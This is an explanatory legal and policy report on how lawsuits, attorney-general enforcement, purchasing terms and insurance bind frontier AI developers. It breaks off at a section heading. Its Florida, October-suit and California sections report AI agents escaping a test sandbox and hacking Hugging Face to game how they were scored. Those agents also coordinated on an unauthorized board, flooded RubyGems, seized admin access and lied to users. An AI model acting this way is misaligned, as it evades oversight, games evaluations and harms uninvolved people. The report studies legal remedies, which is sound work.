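# How courts, government purchasing and insurance impose safety duties on AI developers when legislatures stall

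## What safety duties can bind AI developers without a new law

A safety duty is an obligation to take some precaution against harm, such as testing a product before selling it or warning the people who use it. In most dangerous industries, a legislature writes the main duties into a statute and an agency enforces them. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no general safety law for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The companies that build them, called frontier developers, still face demands about safety. State attorneys general and federal agencies press them using existing powers, injured people sue, government departments write terms into contracts, and insurers decide what they will cover.

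### A stalled Congress and a fight over state laws

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, including one with audit and incident-reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By December 4, three serious frontier bills were under consideration, each of which would let the government block a dangerous model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None is law, though the prospects may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Most of the strongest bill, the SAFE AI Act, would not take effect for 18 months, so even a quick vote would leave developers mostly under existing law until the middle of 2028.

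Some states have passed AI safety laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. Under both laws the company writes its own plan, and neither state sets the level of safety the plan must reach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this approach. Elsewhere, according to Levy (2026) in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, legislators have given up wide-ranging bills that governors had vetoed or derailed and introduced narrower ones, for instance on chatbots and children.

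The federal government has meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that address AI, but the Senate struck the ban 99 to 1 on July 1. Supporters tried again that November through the annual defense bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress in protest (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left the provision out.

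President Trump then acted without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that keep them. Only the Constitution, a treaty, a statute or a regulation authorized by statute can displace a state law, and an executive order alone cannot, so the administration also said it would draft a preemption bill for Congress. It promised that the bill would not preempt state laws on child safety or on the states' own purchasing of AI.

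States kept legislating, and in June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, revived preemption in a draft called the Great American AI Act. It paired new federal duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year bar on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it preempted so much. The administration also kept up its campaign against state AI laws. A July proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). By December,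 none of the three frontier bills in Congress would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

The White House's direct requests to AI developers are mostly voluntary. A June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity did not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). In September, the White House issued another order and reached an accord with industry. The vice president presented both as proof that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord, and have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards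 for technical controls by the end of January. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Informal pressure may go further than the written pledges, since Hashim and colleagues say that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

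### Whether preemption would stop ordinary lawsuits

If Congress enacted a clause like the one in the June draft, most suits under general law could probably still proceed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the clause as aimed at state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Statutes against deceptive business practices and the law of negligence apply to every trade. In two 2025 advisories, the California Attorney General's office reminded companies that develop, sell or use AI of their obligations under existing law.

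A federal law that preempts state rules may also block injury suits, because the Supreme Court has read preemption clauses both ways. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a suit over a boat motor without a propeller guard, the justices held that a federal bar on a state "law or regulation" did not block injury claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), they held that a bar on differing state "requirements" for medical devices did block them, reasoning that a jury's verdict can force a design change just as a statute can. A suit may fail even when the federal statute expressly preserves injury claims. The statute in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) did so, but the plaintiff, whose car had no airbag, lost because federal regulators had deliberately left carmakers a choice of restraints.

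A developer ordered by a state court to change how it trains models could similarly argue that the order is state law "targeting the development of AI models". That argument would be much harder to make against suits over misleading advertising or harm to a customer. Congress could also draft a wider clause. One late Senate compromise in 2025 would have exempted general laws on unfair practices only where they put no undue or disproportionate burden on AI systems, and defendants would have litigated the meaning of that condition for years.

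### Four channels, and how each comes to bind

Public officials can use their existing powers to bind AI developers. A state attorney general can enforce the state's consumer-protection statute, a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and can sue over a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Federal agencies and charity regulators have other powers that sometimes apply to AI companies. The most important remedy for safety is the injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, rather than pay money.

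Injured people can sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. They usually claim negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take the care a reasonable actor would take and foreseeable harm resulted. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay however careful it was, but courts apply that rule only to a limited set of activities and products. A plaintiff may also allege a design defect, meaning that the product is unreasonably dangerous because of its design, not just because of how the company made one unit. Defendants dispute whether software counts as a product.

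Governments buy AI, and a large buyer can insist on terms. It may ask for test results, incident reports or an indemnity, which is a promise to pay the other party's losses. Sellers can decline the contract, so purchasing can impose duties only on companies that want the business.

Insurers become involved when a developer, or a business that uses its models, seeks coverage for its risks. In underwriting, the insurer decides whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. Those conditions may push the company to take better precautions. The insurer can also write an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. The company then bears that loss itself and decides on its own how to respond.

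Filing a lawsuit creates no safety duty. The complaint contains the plaintiff's allegations and the orders the plaintiff wants, though newspapers often report those orders as if the court had issued them. The duty comes with a judgment, which can be appealed, and a judge can punish a company that defies an injunction. Many cases settle before judgment. A private settlement is only a contract, but if the parties have the court enter its terms as an order, it becomes a consent judgment, and a judge can punish a breach of that too. A term in a government contract binds the parties who signed it. An insurance condition is the mildest of these duties. No court will order a developer to comply with it, but the insurer may refuse to pay a claim if the developer has not complied.

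Five questions help compare the channels: who can start the process, what standard applies, who is bound by the result, whether the channel acts before or after harm, and what happens after a breach. The usual answers are below.

| | Existing powers | Injury suits | Government purchasing | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | An attorney general or agency | The injured person or the family | The government that is buying | A company that seeks cover |
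| Standard | Unfairness, deception or nuisance | Reasonable care or safe design | Whatever the contract specifies | The insurer's own estimate of risk |
| Whom it binds | The defendant | The defendant, though other companies watch the precedent | The supplier, sometimes its subcontractors | The policyholder |
| Before or after harm | Either | Almost always after | Before | Conditions before, payment after |
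| Cost of a breach | Penalties, or punishment for contempt | Damages | Damages or a lost contract | A refused claim or lost cover |

### Four kinds of danger

Courts are most familiar with harm to users. The California Attorney General's office lists harms such as AI outputs that drive people toward self-harm and chatbots that take part in sexual roleplay with children. It also cites reports of a young Californian who died by suicide after engaging with a chatbot. In such cases, both the victim and the product they were using can be identified.

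Misuse means that criminals or attackers use a model to harm other people, for example by faking a voice for a scam or breaking into a system through a software flaw the model found. The victim may never have dealt with the developer, and the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm.

In a loss of control, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) act outside the limits their developer set, and the developer fails to stop them in time. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which gave members of Congress an example to cite. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the bill that followed. Loss of control can occur during internal deployment, when a developer uses or tests a model inside the company. In that case, there is no sale to regulate under a consumer-protection statute, and there may be no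 contract with anyone outside the company.

A catastrophe counts as society-wide because of its size, whatever its cause. SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The worst events that people in the field worry about would be far larger, and no company or insurer could pay for the damage.

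### Liability compared with regulation

Three of the four channels work partly through the prospect of paying for harm, so it matters how well that prospect controls risk without a regulator. The standard treatment is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984). Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives the underlying model most compactly in a later encyclopedia article, *liability for accidents* (2008). In this model, strict liability and negligence can each lead a company to take the level of care that is best for society, without any regulator. Let *x* be what the company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if one happens. The best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, the company pays *h* after every accident, so it faces that same total and chooses the best level.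 Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the best level, meeting that requirement is the company's cheapest option.

Shavell's four considerations show where this result fails. One is knowledge of the risk, which favors liability when a company understands its activity better than any official and can therefore choose better precautions than an official could prescribe. Frontier developers do know their models best, but the argument holds only if they also know the dangers well enough to price them, which is doubtful for a new kind of model.

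How well liability deters harm also depends on whether the injurer can pay. A company that could cause more harm than its assets could cover takes too little care, because part of the loss will fall on others. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose an accident would cause $100 million in harm, and a $1 million precaution would cut its probability from 5 to 2 percent. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces expected harm by $3 million. But under strict liability, a company with only $30 million in assets would reduce its expected damages by just $900,000, so it would skip the precaution. Under negligence, the same company would take the precaution, because doing so removes its liability altogether and avoids $1.5 million in expected damages. With $10 million in assets, it would skip the precaution under either rule.

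The third consideration is the chance that an injurer will escape suit. Victims may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. In theory, a court can offset this by raising damages. For example, if injurers are held liable for only one harm in four, damages of four times the harm restore their incentive to take care. This works only if the company can pay the multiplied damages, so it fails when the harm alone is already more than the company can pay.

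The last consideration is administrative cost. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But it spends nothing until harm occurs, while a regulator must inspect even those who are careful. Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model that this makes negligence inherently cheaper to enforce than regulation. Waiting for harm is clearly dangerous, however, where the first accident could be catastrophic.

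Shavell's encyclopedia article describes a limit of negligence law that matters for AI laboratories. Courts examine how carefully a company acted, but they generally ignore how much of a risky activity it undertook, or whether it should have undertaken it at all. A company that has met the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it does too much of the activity. Shavell gives research and development as an example of conduct that courts would find hard to bring within the standard. A jury can decide whether a developer tested a model properly, but it is much less likely to decide that nobody should have trained the model.

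Insurance can partly restore a company's incentive to take care, or weaken it further. If the insurer can observe how careful the company is, it can charge a premium equal to the expected harm, which again gives the company reason to choose the best level of care. If the insurer can't observe this, full cover would remove the reason for caution, so insurers typically sell only partial cover, and care still tends to fall short of that level.

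Shavell thought it broadly sensible that liability governed the typical tort while direct regulation governed serious hazards to health and the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he analyzed the case where a regulator lacks knowledge and injurers may be unable to pay or may escape suit. In that case, neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk as far as it should, and using both is generally better than relying on one.

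## How state attorneys general use consumer-protection law

Injury suits deter too little partly because, as Shavell observed, many victims' losses are too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A state attorney general can fill some of that gap by suing on behalf of the public. Under a typical consumer-protection statute, the attorney general can seek both penalties and an injunction, usually without proving that any particular customer believed a false claim and lost money as a result.

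### From subpoena to court order

An attorney general can usually demand evidence before suing. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testimony. According to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*, she asked for records on advertising, user engagement, health data, minors and seniors, and the internal policies governing OpenAI's models. The investigation now involves 42 states. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). A subpoena does not force a company to change its product, but it can show officials what the company knew about a danger while it was telling the public the product was safe.

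Some attorneys general began with a public demand instead. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, 15 states, led by Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird, wrote to the company. They alleged that OpenAI had let an agent run without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous cyber activity, and had never confirmed that the test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The agent escaped through a software vulnerability and reached the internet. The states told OpenAI to stop all such tests until it could show that it would run them "in a controlled and responsible way", according to the Alabama Attorney General, who is investigating whether OpenAI violated Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. OpenAI could legally ignore the letter, but if another agent escaped, the company would find it hard to argue that it had not been warned.

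If the evidence is strong enough, the attorney general files a complaint. The two sides can settle at any point, by private agreement or consent judgment. If they go to trial and the state wins, the court can order the company to stop the illegal practice and impose a penalty for each violation. The statute caps the penalty per violation but often leaves the court to decide what counts as a violation, which might be each advertisement, customer or conversation. For a product with millions of users, that decision can affect the total penalty more than the cap does.

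### How a safety claim becomes a standard

Consumer-protection statutes commonly ban deceptive and unfair practices. The usual test for deception, which many state courts follow, comes from a 1983 Federal Trade Commission policy statement. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. Leaving out an important fact can be enough, and the company need not have meant to mislead anyone.

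This test lets an attorney general use a company's own statements as a safety standard. Suppose a developer tells parents that its chatbot blocks conversations about self-harm, and the state collects evidence that it often doesn't. The judge only has to compare the developer's claim with that evidence, not decide how safe a chatbot ought to be, which would be difficult without a statute or an expert agency.

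In 2024, Texas applied its decades-old consumer-protection statute to an AI company. Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarized patient records, had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate below one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it accepted modest duties to explain how it calculates such figures and to tell customers about potentially harmful uses of its products.

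The theory works best on specific claims like that one. Courts treat vague boasts as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable customer would take as a statement of fact. A court has much more to test when a company describes a particular safeguard, or says it tests every model in a particular way, than when it calls safety "core to our mission."

Deception law might also help states enforce voluntary pledges, such as AI companies' promise to the White House to hire outside safety auditors. If a company advertised that promise to customers without intending to keep it, an attorney general could argue that it had deceived them. The state would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is easier for a promise about parental controls than for one about auditing unreleased models.

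Under the unfairness theory, a company could lose even if it had made no safety claims. The federal test, which many states borrow, treats a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. But the judge then has to weigh the product's dangers against its benefits, much as in a negligence case, without the company's own promise as a standard. The theory also fits harm to customers better than harm to strangers, such as the owner of a server that an AI agent has broken into.

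### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Attorney General James Uthmeier brought ten counts, including violations of the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. He also alleged a public nuisance. The complaint opens with a screenshot in which OpenAI describes its parental controls as "Built with safety in mind", followed by "Not so" as the first words of Uthmeier's reply.

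The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) follows the deception theory closely. It first lists OpenAI's public statements, including posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, advertisements showing it helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida alleges that the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The state contrasts these claims with evidence of unreliability, including a study in which AI chatbots made errors on about 45 percent of questions about world events. It also cites the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and alleges that the man accused of a deadly shooting at Florida State University in 2025 used ChatGPT as well.

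The assurances to parents are more useful to Florida than Altman's remark about experts, which looks like puffery. They are more specific, and they concern the users whose safety is in dispute.

Florida seeks damages, the surrender of profits, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The state alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida use ChatGPT. If a court found one violation for each of 20,000 such children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. Florida's other requests include orders to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without parental consent, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by the privacy group EPIC.

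Uthmeier also sued Altman personally. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by The Innovation Attorney, explains that Florida's statute allows this when an officer directed deceptive practices or knowingly permitted them. Being chief executive is not enough, so Florida alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and approved the conduct at issue. If the claim succeeds, executives at other laboratories would have a reason to check safety claims before approving them, even if their company could easily afford a penalty.

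The state also tried to keep the case in its own courts by bringing only state-law claims and expressly disclaiming any federal ones. In September, a federal judge ruled that the suit belonged in state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The judge held that complete preemption did not apply. Under that doctrine, courts treat a state claim as federal when a federal statute thoroughly dominates the field. The ruling decided only which court will hear the case, so OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption as a defense in state court.

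On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. By then the dispute extended well beyond deceptive advertising. He cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and hacked into other organizations' servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge, according to Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*. Florida asked the court to bar OpenAI and Altman from developing models without guardrails from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. This request was drastic, but narrower than the halt to ChatGPT's development that some headlines described. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion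 as under deliberation.

Florida courts normally grant a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff shows that it will probably win, that damages could not repair the harm it faces, and that the order would serve the public interest. The judge must also describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. A ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida would fit these rules fairly well. A duty to use "third-party guardrails" would be much harder to write, since the judge would have to say who may supply them and what they must prevent. Such a duty is also only loosely related to the original claim that OpenAI misled its customers.

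### The eight suits of October 14

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day, each in its own state court. Like Florida, they rely on consumer-protection law. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents.

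The states also allege that OpenAI's models hacked other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Idaho blames the company for "disturbing cyberattacks, and now a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

The states argue that consumer-protection law applies to a model's escape during an internal test, even though nobody had bought the model, because OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. They treat the escape as evidence that the company tested less carefully than it led people to believe, which would make a public statement about ChatGPT false. The argument is plausible if OpenAI made specific claims about how it tests its models, but weaker if the claims were general or concerned only the products that customers use.

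The states want penalties and changes to ChatGPT. Their most ambitious request is for the courts to bar OpenAI "from developing AI models that can improve themselves" unless the company can ensure that those models are "aligned with human values". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes this wording from Reuters. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) attributes the request only to "some of the legal demands", so it may not appear in all eight complaints.

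No court has granted such an order, and a judge who wanted to would face several problems. It is unclear whether the ban would cover only a model that rewrites itself without human help or any model that helps engineers train its successor. Researchers have no agreed test for alignment with human values, so OpenAI could not know in advance what evidence would satisfy the court. The remedy also goes far beyond the alleged offense. If OpenAI exaggerated its safety testing, the natural order would require it to correct its statements, or perhaps to test as thoroughly as it had claimed. To justify banning a whole line of research, the states would probably need the unfairness theory, and would have to prove that the research itself is likely to injure consumers.

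OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and the version of ChatGPT for teenagers it introduced in August. It also said it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). In court, OpenAI will probably argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's output as speech, and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis.

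The August changes complicate the case because OpenAI can argue that they already fixed the problem. An injunction is meant to prevent future violations, and all of the states' allegations may concern events before the changes. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families, found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

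Attorneys general have since tried other legal tools. California sued OpenAI in November, calling it a public nuisance, and Arizona opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over rogue agents' apparent infiltration of banks (Claims Journal, *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents*, 2026).

### What the suits against Meta produced

None of these suits has reached judgment. The closest precedent is New Mexico's case against Meta over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. The state argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they were not. In 2026, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. The act allows at most $5,000 per violation, which implies at least 75,000 violations. In August, a judge ordered a further $567 million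 in relief, bringing the total to $942 million.

Attorneys general from 42 jurisdictions took part in litigation against Meta in 2023. In August 2026, the company settled the claims of nearly every state, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, and agreed to add stronger child-safety measures to both platforms. The Associated Press put the settlement at $18 billion. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* says "up to" that amount, while Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) puts it at $16.7 billion.

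These results show that a deception case can succeed at trial against one of the world's richest companies, and that many states acting together can obtain changes to a product as well as money. Meta's revenue was roughly $200 billion in 2025, so New Mexico's total equals less than two days of revenue and the national settlement about a month. For a company of that size, the required changes to the product may matter more than the payment.

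The process was also slow, taking almost three years from the 2023 suits to the settlement. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and its next flagship, GPT-5.5, in April, so a case against OpenAI that took as long would outlast many models. Such a delay matters more for an order about how to test the next model than for one requiring a lasting feature such as parental controls. Meta's case concerned an existing product and the company's own young users, so it offers little evidence that a state court would supervise research on models that nobody outside the company has used.

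### Objections to making policy by lawsuit

Critics of these suits can fairly complain that prosecutors are making policy. Attorneys general are mostly elected politicians who choose their own targets, and they do not have to consult the public or hire technical experts before they demand a change. Seven of the eight states that sued in October have Republican attorneys general. Defenders of the suits can answer that legislatures wrote broad bans on purpose, because no statute could list every dishonest practice in advance, and that a judge must approve any order. New York and California, both led by Democrats, also head the wider investigation, so concern about OpenAI crosses party lines. This defense is persuasive when a state asks a company to stop making false claims, but much less so when a state asks to decide which kinds of AI research may proceed. No legislature made that choice when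 it banned deceptive advertising. Judicial approval is also a weaker check on a settlement, because neither side argues against the terms.

OpenAI objects that a lawsuit binds only one company. Meta's settlement did not apply to its competitors either, but Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar measures, presumably to avoid bearing the cost alone. Attorneys general can also reuse a successful legal theory. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* argues that other states could adapt Kentucky's suit against a chatbot company under their own statutes, and 35 attorneys general have pressed xAI, the developer of Grok, over sexual images made without consent. This gradual spread may be good enough for harm to teenagers, but it would work badly for self-improving models. An order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to continue the same research,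 and could mainly change which company developed such a model first.

Separate suits may also produce conflicting orders. The October cases and Florida's are before nine state courts, which could define violations differently and require different safeguards. A company can often avoid a conflict by following the strictest order everywhere, and the Meta settlement showed that states can agree on common terms. But the strictest order on model development would in practice govern the whole country. OpenAI could restrict ChatGPT for teenagers in Iowa alone, but it could not sensibly train a separate frontier model for Iowa. One state judge could then set national policy, the outcome supporters of federal preemption most want to avoid.

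The deception theory could also encourage companies to promise less. If specific safety claims create liability, lawyers may advise a developer to publish fewer test results and describe its safeguards vaguely, which would leave customers and researchers knowing less about the risks. States can partly counter this with the unfairness theory, which does not require a promise, and with the rule that leaving out an important fact can itself be deceptive. Disclosure laws counter it more firmly, because developers that must publish safety plans under SB 53 or the RAISE Act cannot avoid scrutiny by staying silent. However, developers can still write cautious plans that promise little and so give an attorney general little to enforce.

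## California's public nuisance case over escaped AI agents

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The eight states that sued in October cite the attack mainly as evidence that OpenAI deceived its customers. Bonta alleges deception too, but he also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a claim that could succeed even if the company had never sold a product. His suit is therefore the main test of whether existing law applies when a developer loses control of AI agents inside its laboratory.

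### The attack and its discovery

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was evaluating experimental models in a sandbox, a testing environment meant to have no connection to the outside world. Agents running on those models reached the internet, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the attackers between July 9 and July 13 and estimates that they were inside its systems for about two and a half days (EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026)).

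OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It announced the incident publicly on July 21.

In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's own August report, however, described them as seeking answers to their evaluation tasks. In both accounts, the agents attacked another company to do better on a test.

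The agents' motive probably matters little in court. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Bonta's lawyers therefore call the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismiss talk of rogue AI as science fiction.

### Eighty losses of control and a disputed subpoena

In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta tries to show that the attack was part of a pattern, not just an accident that OpenAI has since fixed. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models, although it assured the public that it ran these sessions under strict control. He claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already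 escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He also alleges that swarms of agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

The state claims that months earlier, in May and June, agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, and made roughly 17,000 edits to a website called DseWiki. RubyGems stopped accepting new registrations for several days in May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages.

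Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), the Guardian reported the figure without explaining what the incidents were. Some may have been far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, so the count proves little about danger until the state describes them. But it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the July escape was unforeseeable.

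The state says it can't describe all the incidents because OpenAI won't. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September and served the company with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state says "far more is required" (quoted in Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to.

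A lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get this evidence, because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a company that refuses. The evidence should still exist, since the 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI about the attack told it not to destroy any (Park, 2026, in *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI*). Even if Bonta never wins an order about testing, the case could show how often agents escape and how quickly their developer notices.

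### Whether unsafe testing is a public nuisance

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that injures health, or that obstructs the free use of property so as to interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court added that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. Bonta is suing under section 3494 of the code, which lets authorized officials abate, or end, a public nuisance.

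The state must first identify a right that the public shares, such as the right to use a road or river or to breathe clean air. Hugging Face's servers are private property, and breaking into them wrongs the company, just as a burglary wrongs the owner of the house. In *City of Chicago v. Beretta* (2004), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a nuisance suit against gun makers partly because the city was asserting its residents' individual rights not to be assaulted, rather than a public right.

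Bonta answers that the danger extends to anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The RubyGems allegations may help him more than the attack on Hugging Face, because if agents flooded a shared library until it had to stop accepting new users, the interference would resemble a blocked road. The state would still have to prove that OpenAI's agents caused the closure.

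California courts decide whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing the gravity of the harm against the social value of the conduct. OpenAI has a serious argument that its conduct had social value, because testing dangerous models is itself a safety measure. A developer can't measure a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to hack, so it may have good reason to switch off the refusals. The state's best reply is to accept the test but argue that OpenAI should have used better isolation and monitoring, which would have preserved most of the research's value and removed much of the danger. In terms of Shavell's model, these precautions would have cost less than the harm they were likely to prevent.

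The hardest question may be whether a risk of future harm is enough to support a nuisance claim. The July attack is over, and nobody has reported a death or injury from it. A plaintiff seeking damages for a nuisance must show actual harm, but courts can issue an injunction against threatened harm. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical-waste landfill and dig up its contents, even though the operator had state permits and the expected disaster had not yet occurred. The court relied on evidence that a dangerous accident was highly probable. One justice argued in a separate opinion that a lower probability should be enough when the harm would be severe.

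That last idea would help California, since Bonta warns that escaped agents could hack into the power grid. His complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. But while engineers could test what the chemicals in Wilsonville would do if they mixed, experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a judge might hesitate to rest an order on their estimates. The state has much better evidence that agents will break into more computers, because they have done so repeatedly. California would be wiser to rest its case on that harm and treat catastrophe as a further reason for caution.

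An abatement order could require OpenAI to stop testing in unsafe ways. It might also require the company to pay for cleanup, since courts sometimes make defendants pay to remove a hazard. By analogy, a court could order OpenAI to find and repair whatever its agents left behind on other people's systems. An order to fund better security for the whole internet would be much harder to justify, because criminals and other companies' agents also create the need for it.

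### Lead paint and opioids

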